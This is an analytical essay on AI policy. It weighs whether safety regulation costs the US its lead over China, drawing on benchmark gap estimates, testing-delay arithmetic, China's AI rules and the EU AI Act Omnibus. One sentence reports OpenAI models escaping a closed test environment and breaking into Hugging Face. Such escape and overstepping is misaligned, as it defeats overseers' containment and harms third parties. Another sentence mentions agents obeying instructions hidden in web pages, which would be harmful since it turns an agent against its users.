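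The word "safety" may make these differences harder to see. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words appear near it in official texts from 2023 to 2025 more often than chance would predict. The closest word was "health" in European texts and "robustness" in American ones. In Chinese texts, the closest word to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". Word counts can't show how officials apply a rule, but they suggest that governments can sign the same statement on AI safety while meaning to protect different things.

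## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

The race argument against safety rules works only if the rules would slow American developers enough for China to catch up. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts the aim of staying ahead but argues that dropping safety rules would achieve it only if a lead won by moving faster would last, the rules slow developers appreciably, and the speed gained is worth the added risk. Abiri rejects all three premises, though his evidence that leads are short is better than his evidence that safety rules do little to slow developers.

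### How long the American lead is

People who expect the lead to last point to the price of data centres, the limits on selling chips to China, and the difficulty of replacing a model once a customer's software depends on it. The gap in resources is large. The United States has received 72 percent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022, and China about 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

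Abiri replies that these resources haven't kept Chinese models far behind. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. He argues that AI spreads quickly because training gets cheaper every year, developers publish many of their models, and researchers change jobs often and take their know-how with them.

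Those two tests probably make the follower look closer than it is. Voters can't easily tell apart two good answers to an everyday question, and once every leading model gets nearly all of a test right, the gap on that test shrinks. A better method is to ask how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. Most researchers who do this compare open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models, the best of which are American.

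*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) and the research group Epoch AI use general indexes of ability, while *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* look only at cybersecurity. CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, combines five subjects. According to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026), David Sacks gave his own figure in June while warning that overregulation could make the country lose its lead.

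| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open-weight model and closed models, general ability | 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| UK AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months in July 2026 |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months in October 2026 |
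| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | About 8 months in April 2026 |
| Sacks, in Moriarty | China and the United States | 6 to 9 months in June 2026 |

The date of measurement explains some of the spread. Raschka counts the days since a closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. That gap was 64 days when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. It had grown to 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared.

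The measured size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own tests before it saw any results, kept some of them private, and put the gap at eight months. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 percent. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test, the scores were 44 and 78 percent. Developers can tune a model for a public test, and the test's answers may have leaked into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a gap of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

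CAISI combines its test results using a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as good, although the two models look similar on the most popular tests.

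The gap also varies by subject. Raschka puts Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, only 95 days behind at its release. But it scored 32.2 percent in the British and American test of its hacking ability, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). UK AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on long attacks that a model has to plan for itself. Barry's estimate for cybersecurity rests on the next version, GLM-5.3, which scored between two American models released in March and April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in an October issue of Epoch's newsletter that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

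The gap between open-weight and closed models differs from the gap between countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than the best Chinese one. All the measured estimates also use publicly available models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real American lead would be longer. Sacks's figure is plausible, since it is close to CAISI's, but Raschka's is just as reasonable for the models people can use.

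### Whether a short lead could grow

The best reply to Abiri is that even a lead of a few months will grow once AI speeds up AI research, a process known as an intelligence explosion. Rhodium Group notes that the leading laboratories have begun to use their models to develop the next ones.

Faster AI research could make a country's lead matter more in two ways. Suppose China follows the same path as the United States, three months behind. If research speeds up equally in both countries, the lead stays at three months but covers more progress. At four times today's speed, a three-month lead would cover as much progress as a one-year lead does now. The lead could also lengthen, because AI systems that do research run on chips, and the United States has far more chips. A company could keep its best model for its own research, where rivals couldn't use it or copy it. Interconnects' *My bets on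 open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories can train on feedback from their users, and that revenue attracts more investment.

The published data don't show this happening yet. UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025 and, more recently, a gap of 4 to 7 months, so the followers have been catching up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The best closed models manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. That is about 0.8 of a doubling, and the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so open models are about 4.4 months behind. The task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so they would draw level in about 11 months if both rates continued.

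Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and two growth rates are unlikely to hold steady for a year. UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 are also weak evidence of whether open models will match the jump in hacking ability that American models made in April 2026. More importantly, tests of released models would not detect a lead that grows through private use of AI. Abiri himself accepts that dropping safety rules might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. A growing lead therefore remains possible, and that possibility affects some kinds of safety rule much more than others.

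### What AI safety rules have cost so far

One argument that rules slow developers down is that companies of every size have to write the same documents, so the fixed costs fall hardest on small ones. Abiri concedes that this can happen. According to one estimate he cites, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. In a survey, 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and some stopped offering mortgages. In AI, delay may be worse than these costs, because a model can become outdated within a few months.

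American AI safety laws are so new that few people have measured what they cost. They mostly require documents, which cost money to produce but don't delay a release. The smallest developer covered by New York's law would have revenue of about $500 million. If compliance took 20 people at $500,000 each, which is a guess, it would cost that developer $10 million, or 2 percent of its revenue.

The clearest delays so far came in June 2026, when White House interventions held back the two Anthropic models for 18 days and the full launch of GPT-5.6 for about two weeks. Both delays are short compared with any estimate of the American lead, but future delays could be longer if more models needed review and the government had too few people to test them.

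Drug approval times suggest how much staffing matters. Abiri reports that the FDA's median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress set target dates and let the agency charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. He argues from this that good procedures make regulation faster. They did in this case, but a 9.9-month wait would still use up the lead in AI by almost any estimate.

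Abiri's other evidence that safety rules cost little is weaker. British financial start-ups in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15 percent more money and got authorisation faster. That shows that help with existing rules is useful, but not that a new rule is harmless. IBM reported big time savings after adopting standards for recording where its data came from, but it did so voluntarily and was reporting on itself. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI rules, but the 57 percent who called clear regulation the main thing that would help a market grow were talking about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies.

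### Lessons from environmental rules

Economists have studied how regulation affects competitiveness for much longer in environmental policy than in AI. In 1995 Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* that strict but flexible rules can make companies stronger. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of wasted resources, and that a rule forces managers to look for savings they had overlooked. For example, Dutch flower growers responded to limits on pesticides and fertiliser by growing flowers in water and rock wool inside closed greenhouses. This reduced their chemical use, improved the flowers and lowered handling costs.

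Critics replied in the same journal that such cases exist but that the savings are small next to the total cost of environmental rules. Later evidence mostly supports the critics on this point, but it does not support the fear that rules ruin industries. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that rules harmed trade, jobs and productivity in the short run, with the harm concentrated in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. These effects were small compared with normal changes in production. The rules also encouraged companies to invent cleaner technology, but the gains generally did not cover the companies' costs.

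Abiri cites both works but concludes more optimistically that environmental rules show there is no need to choose between safety and innovation. He also credits California's electric car rules with producing Tesla. The rules did help Tesla, which earned money by selling credits to other carmakers, but one company's success doesn't show how they affected the industry as a whole.

The evidence that environmental rules have a small cost is the better guide for AI, but most of those studies measure money, jobs and trade over years. They don't show what happens when a rule delays a company by three weeks in an industry where the leader is three months ahead. The comparison is therefore good for AI rules that require documents but much weaker for rules that make a company wait.

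### China's own AI rules

In January 2025 Sacks wrote that Biden's executive order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added that China obviously would not. By then China had for well over a year required companies to register AI services and assess their security.

Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company may have to file its algorithm with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service, such as a chatbot, to the public in mainland China. Baidu waited about six months to release ERNIE Bot to the public, a delay Chinese media blamed on the rules. The process sped up after the first approvals. Eleven companies had completed their filings by early September 2023, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Abiri reports that most leading models were approved within weeks once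 the paperwork became standard.

Much of the assessment concerns the content of a model's output, including whether it respects "core socialist values". Under a technical standard of February 2024, companies must put at least 1,000 test questions to a model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The regulator also softened its first draft of the rules. The final version dropped a general licensing requirement and a clause requiring companies to guarantee that output is true, and it does not cover research or internal use.

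Scholars disagree about how much China's rules burden its companies. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the 2023 rules "quite heavy-handed", while the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Both may be right if the rules are strict on paper but officials enforce them leniently for companies they want to succeed. Rhodium expects that models that are good at hacking will revive Beijing's interest in regulating the most capable systems, even as Beijing tries not to slow its own developers.

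Chinese developers do face checks before release, contrary to the claim that they face none. Companies can gain ground under such checks, since the gap on Abiri's benchmarks shrank most in the first year or so after the rules took effect. But the checks delayed Baidu by half a year, and nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done without them. Because these checks examine a model's politics, they also don't show how burdensome it would be to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

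### What a testing delay does to the lead

The following numbers are invented to illustrate how delay and copying combine. Suppose an American laboratory releases four models a year and a compulsory test delays each one by half a month. If every delay pushes back all the work that follows, the laboratory loses two months a year. Now suppose that half of its Chinese rival's progress comes from copying released American models, for example by training on their outputs. That half slows down too, so the rival loses one month. The lead shrinks by about one month a year, not two.

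The yearly loss is the number of releases a year, times the delay to each, times the share of the delay that carries over to the next model, times the share of the rival's progress that does not come from copying. The table assumes four releases a year and changes one or two of the other numbers at a time.

| Case | Delay per release | Share carried over | Rival's progress from copying | Lead lost per year |
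|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | Half a month | 100% | 50% | 1 month |
| Rival copies nothing | Half a month | 100% | 0% | 2 months |
| Rival copies more | Half a month | 100% | 75% | Half a month |
| Longer test | 1 month | 100% | 50% | 2 months |
| Longer test, but most work continues | 1 month | 25% | 50% | Half a month |

Nobody knows the true share of copying, and the offset weakens as the rival catches up and has less to copy. The last row suggests that a test reduces the lead most when other work has to stop for it, and regulators can control whether it does.

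If a rule delays only a model's release, the laboratory can still use the model in its own research and start on the next one, so little of the delay carries over to later models. The rival also has to wait longer to copy the model. The American lead, measured by the laboratories' internal models, might even grow slightly. The company loses some sales and user feedback, although it can keep selling its previous model.

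A rule that delays internal use slows research, because the laboratory has to keep using its older tools. If researchers work one and a half times as fast with the new model, a half-month wait puts them about five days behind. If they work four times as fast, it puts them about 11 days behind. (The setback is the length of the delay multiplied by 1 − 1/speed-up.) The more AI accelerates research, the further behind a given delay puts the laboratory, so the possibility of a growing lead is a serious argument against long delays to internal use but a poor one against tests before release.

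American politicians have not made this distinction. The order that Trump postponed in May 2026 would have let a developer use its own model during the government's review. The export controls on Anthropic three weeks later covered the company's own foreign employees, so they affected work inside the lab. By this reasoning, the controls the administration imposed threatened the country's lead more than the order it postponed.

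### Whether the speed is worth the risk

Even a small loss of speed might matter if a lead protects people. Abiri traces the belief that it does to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski, who argued that peace is more likely when one side is clearly stronger, because the weaker side would be foolish to attack. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

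UK AISI gives the most concrete reason to value a lead. While only closed models can find a certain kind of security flaw, their developers can watch for misuse and defenders have time to fix their systems. Once an equally capable open-weight model is published, nobody can monitor all its users or withdraw it. By this reasoning, a lead of four to seven months gives defenders that long to prepare.

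Epoch's November newsletter reports that in a controlled test, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It found the weaknesses by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A few extra weeks of American lead would have helped those users only if someone had used the time to get the fixes to them sooner.

Abiri's main objection is that a country that races without safeguards accepts permanent dangers for a temporary advantage, since rivals get the same abilities a few months later. This is persuasive for open-weight and stolen models, but less so for a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, as Anthropic did in June. The rapid spread he describes also weakens his argument. If Chinese companies will soon publish models that can help with cyberattacks, an American safety rule can only briefly keep those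 abilities from criminals, though it can also prevent accidents at home.

A country can suffer an AI accident whether or not it leads. Rhodium describes how OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. An American lead over China would not have protected the website. The break-in happened before any release, so a rule that required testing only before release would also have come too late. Rules that cover internal use are best suited to this kind of accident, but the calculation above suggests they would also reduce the lead the most. Regulators could limit that reduction by restricting what an untested model may do, for example by denying it internet access, while still letting researchers use it for ordinary work.

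## Whether safety can be argued for as a competitive advantage

Arguing that a safety rule costs little still treats the rule as a burden. Some supporters go further and claim that safety rules help a country win. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that works with the European Commission's AI Office, calls regulation "a competitive feature" of the European market. It compares AI to a racing car and complains that people judge the car by its acceleration and neglect its steering and brakes.

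The claim that safety is a competitive advantage combines five arguments: buyers adopt what they trust, reliable systems are more useful, the first credible standard spreads abroad, secured models are harder to steal, and preventing a disaster prevents a public backlash that would halt the industry. Each needs its own evidence, and some are much stronger than others.

### Trust and reliability

Buyers often can't tell a safe product from an unsafe one before paying for it. The economist George Akerlof described the result in 1970, using the example of used cars. Buyers who can't spot a bad car offer only an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the market shrinks. A trusted inspector can prevent this. The trust argument works for AI only if buyers can't check safety themselves, believe whoever does the checking, and are holding back because they fear harm.

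Drug approval is the usual precedent for the argument that safety rules can help an industry compete. Since 1962 American companies have had to prove to the FDA that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and doctors now prescribe drugs they could never test themselves. But the economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the annual number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the law passed, and that patients had lost more than they gained. The American drug industry still became the world's largest, helped by high American prices and public research money. So an industry can be strong under strict approval, but this history doesn't prove that approval made it strong.

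AI buyers have been less cautious than the trust argument assumes. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 66 percent used AI regularly but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. American companies have also adopted cheap Chinese models, although government testers found some of them much easier to hijack. Banks and hospitals, which answer to regulators for their mistakes, may care more about an independent check.

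The reliability argument holds only if the failure that a safety rule prevents also hurts the customer, and the customer can see the danger in time. Airlines want aircraft that don't crash. Yet when Boeing was competing with Airbus to sell the 737 MAX, it promised airlines that pilots would not need expensive simulator training, and agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. Boeing left a new flight-control system out of the pilots' manuals. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost Boeing about $20 billion. Safety would have been the more profitable choice, but neither Boeing's managers nor its customers acted as if it would be.

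Making an AI agent safer often makes it more useful to customers too. An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page is both dangerous and a bad assistant. But a model that refuses to explain how a virus spreads is less useful to an honest vaccine researcher, and the people protected by the refusal are not the model's customers. The argument that safety makes AI more reliable therefore supports tests for accidents better than it supports limits on misuse.

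### Spreading standards and stolen models

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread. A company that sells in a large market with strict rules may find it cheaper to follow those rules everywhere than to make two versions of its product. This helps the country that wrote the rules only if its market is too valuable to leave and domestic companies gain more from the rules' spread than foreign ones do.

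Europe famously gained a competitive advantage from the GSM standard for mobile phones. European governments agreed on it in the late 1980s, most of the world adopted it, and Nokia and Ericsson became leading suppliers. But GSM let phones work with one another rather than making them safer, so the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, is a closer precedent for safety regulation. Brazil and many other countries passed similar laws, but no European company came to dominate the internet as a result.

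The AI Act also binds any provider in the world whose models or systems have users in the EU. Nagrath (2026) objects to this in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, arguing that the costs fall mainly on American companies, the leading suppliers, and could help China. If she is right about who pays, the act gives European companies a relative advantage at home, but it also gives Washington a reason to retaliate. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to Europe's digital rules, according to CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*.

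Threats to leave the market have been less serious. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he took the threat back within days. OpenAI later worked on Europe's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, along with other companies.

The argument about theft applies only if stealing is an important way for rivals to catch up and a rule would make companies protect their models better than they already do. In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine company Sinovel bribed an employee of its American supplier, AMSC, to hand over the software that ran its turbines. According to the Justice Department, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. The case shows how much a theft can cost, but also how hard it is to prevent when the thief has legitimate access.

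Requiring developers to guard their model weights would therefore only reduce the risk, because a rival could still train on the outputs of a released model or use weights that the developer publishes. Even so, this is the easiest safety measure to defend to someone who sees AI as a race between countries. SB 53 already requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights.

### The fear of a backlash

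On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Researchers have found no clear health effects, but for about three decades afterward American utilities ordered no reactor that they went on to build. Americans who want AI companies to be careful often cite this halt.

The Three Mile Island accident explains less of the US nuclear industry's decline than people suppose. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates had risen and plants were running far over budget. France kept building reactors through the 1980s. The accident made it harder for the US industry to recover and probably lengthened its decline.

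The nuclear industry's response better supports the argument that safety is a competitive advantage. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects every American plant and compares its performance with the others. Joseph Rees titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because executives understood that one careless company could ruin them all. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum possible output around 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Changes in ownership and competition in electricity markets also helped, but well-run plants were evidently safer and more profitable.

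The backlash argument applies to AI only if a disaster is reasonably likely, rules could prevent it, and the public would blame the whole industry. In that case, a company can't protect itself just by being careful, so careful companies have a commercial reason to want rules for everyone. The argument is weaker between countries, because if an accident led Americans to halt their industry, China might carry on, as France did with nuclear reactors.

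### Europe's change of mind

European officials were the first to try to make trust a national selling point. The European Commission promoted "trustworthy AI" from 2019 and proposed the AI Act in 2021. The act bans a few uses, such as social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour. It requires testing and record-keeping for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, and places few requirements on most others. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The Commission still claims on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

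The claim that safety regulation gives Europe a competitive advantage has some sensible reasoning behind it. A company that complies once can sell in 27 countries, whereas American companies face a growing number of state laws. Technopolis Group adds that early compliance avoids "stop-start" launches, in which a company releases a system, withdraws it after a scandal and then has to rebuild it. The sudden American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 strengthened the case for published rules. In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Toma (2026) describes how Europe's legal stability suddenly looked valuable and Austria hoped to attract leading laboratories, but doubts that regulation can make up for Europe's dependence on American computing power.

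In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness for the European Commission. He counted around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. He argued that only large companies, often foreign ones, could afford to comply with these rules, and he criticised the AI Act's extra duties for models above a threshold of computing power. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) reported that he criticised the GDPR and the AI Act most sharply. It also reported that the EU had 6 percent of worldwide funding for leading AI start-ups, compared with 61 percent for the United States.

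Pressure to delay the AI Act grew in 2025. In July the heads of 40 European technology companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying it, according to PYMNTS. In September Draghi asked for a pause in the high-risk rules (Markeviciute, 2025). He also claimed that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for European companies compared with American ones. According to Lawfare, officials in Brussels began to doubt the "virtuous circle" in which stable regulation would bring growth and innovation. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would loosen several digital laws, including the AI Act.

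### What the Omnibus changed

The European Parliament approved the AI part of the package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on 29 June. The table lists the main changes, drawn from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Rule | Before | After |
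|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Applies from 2 August 2026 | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Applies from 2 August 2027 | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| AI in industrial machinery | AI Act applies directly | The Commission may add AI requirements under a separate machinery law |
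| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure that it is sufficient | Companies must take steps to support it |
| Sexual deepfakes of real people without consent, and AI-made child abuse material | No explicit ban in the AI Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

The legislators kept the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026 as planned. People worried mainly about frontier models therefore lost little, but a job applicant rejected by a biased system has to wait 16 more months for protection.

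The official reason for the delay was missing technical standards, not competitive pressure. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk rules by following these standards, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Enforcing a duty before anyone has explained how to meet it is poor regulation in any industry. Yet Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister who spoke for the Council, presented the law as a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union".

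Pisonero Hernández's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left complained that Europe had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right wanted more simplification. The lawyer Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the demanding rules will still take effect. Tech Policy Press' *The Spillover Effects of EU’s Digital Deregulation Agenda* argues that the word "simplification" disguises a retreat from people's rights.

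Industry pressure certainly played a part. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 articles published around the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The sample covers moments when companies were lobbying hardest, so it can't show how often such claims change a law. It does show that European legislators were hearing the argument long before Draghi lent it his authority.

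The concessions did not satisfy Washington either. Lutnick dismissed the proposal as insufficient within days. ECFR's *Thrown under the omnibus* argues that loosening the rules makes Europe more vulnerable to American pressure, which is plausible because giving way once encourages further demands.

The trust argument proved politically weak in Europe, because leaders who had promoted the rules as a strength came to treat them as a burden. It may still have been right. By December 2026 the high-risk rules had not applied to any product, so nobody knows whether buyers would have preferred systems that met them. At the conference where Draghi asked for a pause, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cited a 67 percent rise in the number of European companies adopting AI. The rise came before the high-risk rules and can't be credited to them, though the prospect of regulation evidently did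 not prevent it.

### Bradford's explanation of Europe's lag

Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, accepts that Europe is far behind. European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 percent. But she denies that strict digital regulation is the reason, and offers four others:

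- Europe's digital market remains divided by country, so a start-up can't grow across it easily.
- Its capital markets are too small to finance fast-growing companies.
- Its bankruptcy laws punish failure harshly, which discourages entrepreneurs from taking risks.
- It has no active policy for attracting skilled immigrants.

The dates support Bradford, since Amazon, Google and Facebook all started between 1994 and 2004 and the GDPR took effect in 2018. Draghi's report also describes a fragmented market and a shortage of finance, so he and Bradford disagree less than the politicians who quote them do. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* uses Bradford's work to argue that the Omnibus addresses the wrong problem.

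The best evidence on the other side is a study of the GDPR. Rebecca Janssen and three other economists examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. These are large losses, but the GDPR also applies to American apps with European users, so the study is better evidence of the law's overall harm than of why Europe trails America. Auer argues in testimony to the US House Judiciary Committee that other causes of the gap are "only one part of the picture". He is probably right that regulation did some harm, most likely to small companies.

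Bradford wrote about digital rules in general, before the AI Act took effect. Her argument shows that a country with strict rules can have a strong technology industry if it has the other conditions the industry needs. This answers the claim that regulation must make the United States lose its lead. It doesn't establish that the AI Act would make European companies stronger, but she doesn't rely on that claim, because she defends the rules as protections for rights and democracy.

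### Growth in Britain and sales at Anthropic

When Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025, the government promised that tackling security risks would "unleash growth". Some of that growth could come from companies that sell testing and auditing. In November 2024 the government counted 524 such firms, only 84 of them specialists. Together they added about £1 billion a year to the economy, and the government estimated that their contribution could reach £6.5 billion by 2035. The estimate is evidence that safety work can be an industry, but not that it helps the companies that have to pay for the audits.

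Anthropic makes the strongest commercial claim, that careful developers win business customers. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of the company, estimated in July 2025 that Anthropic had 32 percent of business use of language models, against 25 percent for OpenAI. The firm attributed much of this to programming, where Anthropic's share was 42 percent. Customers were buying a model that wrote good code. Some may also have liked its developer's caution, but the figures don't separate the two reasons. Anthropic also lost the Pentagon's business because of its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

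### When safety does not pay

The main objection to all five arguments is that they accept competitiveness as the standard for judging safety rules. If supporters defend the rules because they help a country compete, an opponent only has to show that a particular rule doesn't. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, for example, costs money, and no customer will pay more for the result, because the victims of a pandemic are mostly not customers. The trust argument doesn't justify that test, which might be the most important one. Krugman's regret about lending the language of competitiveness to good causes applies here too.

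Chander and Gürses, in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution*, also object to the language of competitiveness. They argue that European officials now treat lost competitiveness as a security threat in order to justify spending public money on technology companies, while the AI Act exempts police and border agencies from public transparency. On this view, a campaigner who argues that safety makes Europe more competitive also strengthens the people who will decide what competitiveness requires. Sander (2026), in *Constructing Security for the Twin Transitions*, quotes European trade unions who feared that Draghi's report would lead to a "bonfire of regulations".

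Several lasting safety laws began with an economic argument, which weakens the objection. Starting in 1879, European governments banned American pork, citing a parasite it sometimes carried. Congress responded with inspection of exported meat, and Germany lifted its ban in 1891. In 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's meatpacking plants, sales fell, and the large packers accepted a law, still in force, that required federal inspection of all meat sold across state lines. They wanted the government's stamp to restore customers' confidence. They also got taxpayers to pay for the inspectors and defeated a proposal to require dates on cans.

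In the 1920s crashes were frightening away passengers and investors, so leaders of the US aircraft industry lobbied for federal rules, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926 required licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. Much of Europe's product-safety law also rests on an economic argument. The EU's treaties let it harmonise national laws to keep the single market working, and it has used that power to regulate toys, machinery and now AI.

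In each case the economic argument helped to pass the law, but the law told regulators to judge harm. A meat inspector has to decide whether a carcass is diseased, not whether condemning it will hurt exports. SEMATECH's environmental funding, by contrast, depended on a competitiveness programme and ended with it. Supporters of AI rules can therefore use the economic argument fairly safely if they keep it out of the text that regulators will apply. A law that told an agency to test models only where this "strengthens American leadership" would make safety permanently secondary to competitiveness.

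### Arguing for ordinary product safety

The alternative is to desecuritize the issue by arguing that AI companies should have the same kind of duties as makers of drugs, cars and lifts, regardless of who is ahead. Europe offers surprisingly good evidence for this approach. The Omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules also banned sexual deepfakes, after a scandal over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. The ban's supporters talked about the dignity of women and the safety of children, and the Greens and the Left welcomed it, though they disliked the rest of the law. *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) describes a similar contrast in September, when von der Leyen boasted of cutting €17 billion a year in administrative costs and, minutes later, announced a new law to protect children online.

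The ban was an easy case because the images have visible victims, complying costs honest companies little, and nobody campaigns for the right to make them. A rule to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened has none of these advantages. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, American regulators also tend to wait for evidence of harm before acting, whereas European law tries to prevent harm in advance. Americans do accept checks on drugs and aircraft before sale, but Congress passed the 1962 drug law after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad.

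Supporters need different arguments for different listeners, and each argument leaves some rules without a defence.

| Argument | Who is likeliest to accept it | What it defends badly |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers adopt what they trust | Banks, hospitals and finance ministries | Rules that protect people who are not customers |
| Reliable systems are more useful | Companies that build or buy AI agents | Limits on deliberate misuse |
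| The first credible standard spreads | Trade officials in large markets | Rules that burden domestic companies most |
| Secured models are harder to steal | Security officials and believers in the race | Public disclosure and rules against bias |
| Avoiding a disaster avoids a backlash | Executives and long-term investors | Rules against small, everyday harms |
| AI is a product like any other | State legislators, judges and parents | Precautions against harms with no precedent |

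The product-safety argument appeals to the most voters but is the least persuasive to a White House that responds to proposals by raising competition with China. The arguments about theft and reliability are more promising there, since the Pentagon also needs systems that follow instructions. Combining these arguments carries some risk. An official who accepts a testing rule only as protection against spies may want the results kept secret, which would make them useless to a hospital choosing a model or a court hearing a claim from someone a model has injured.
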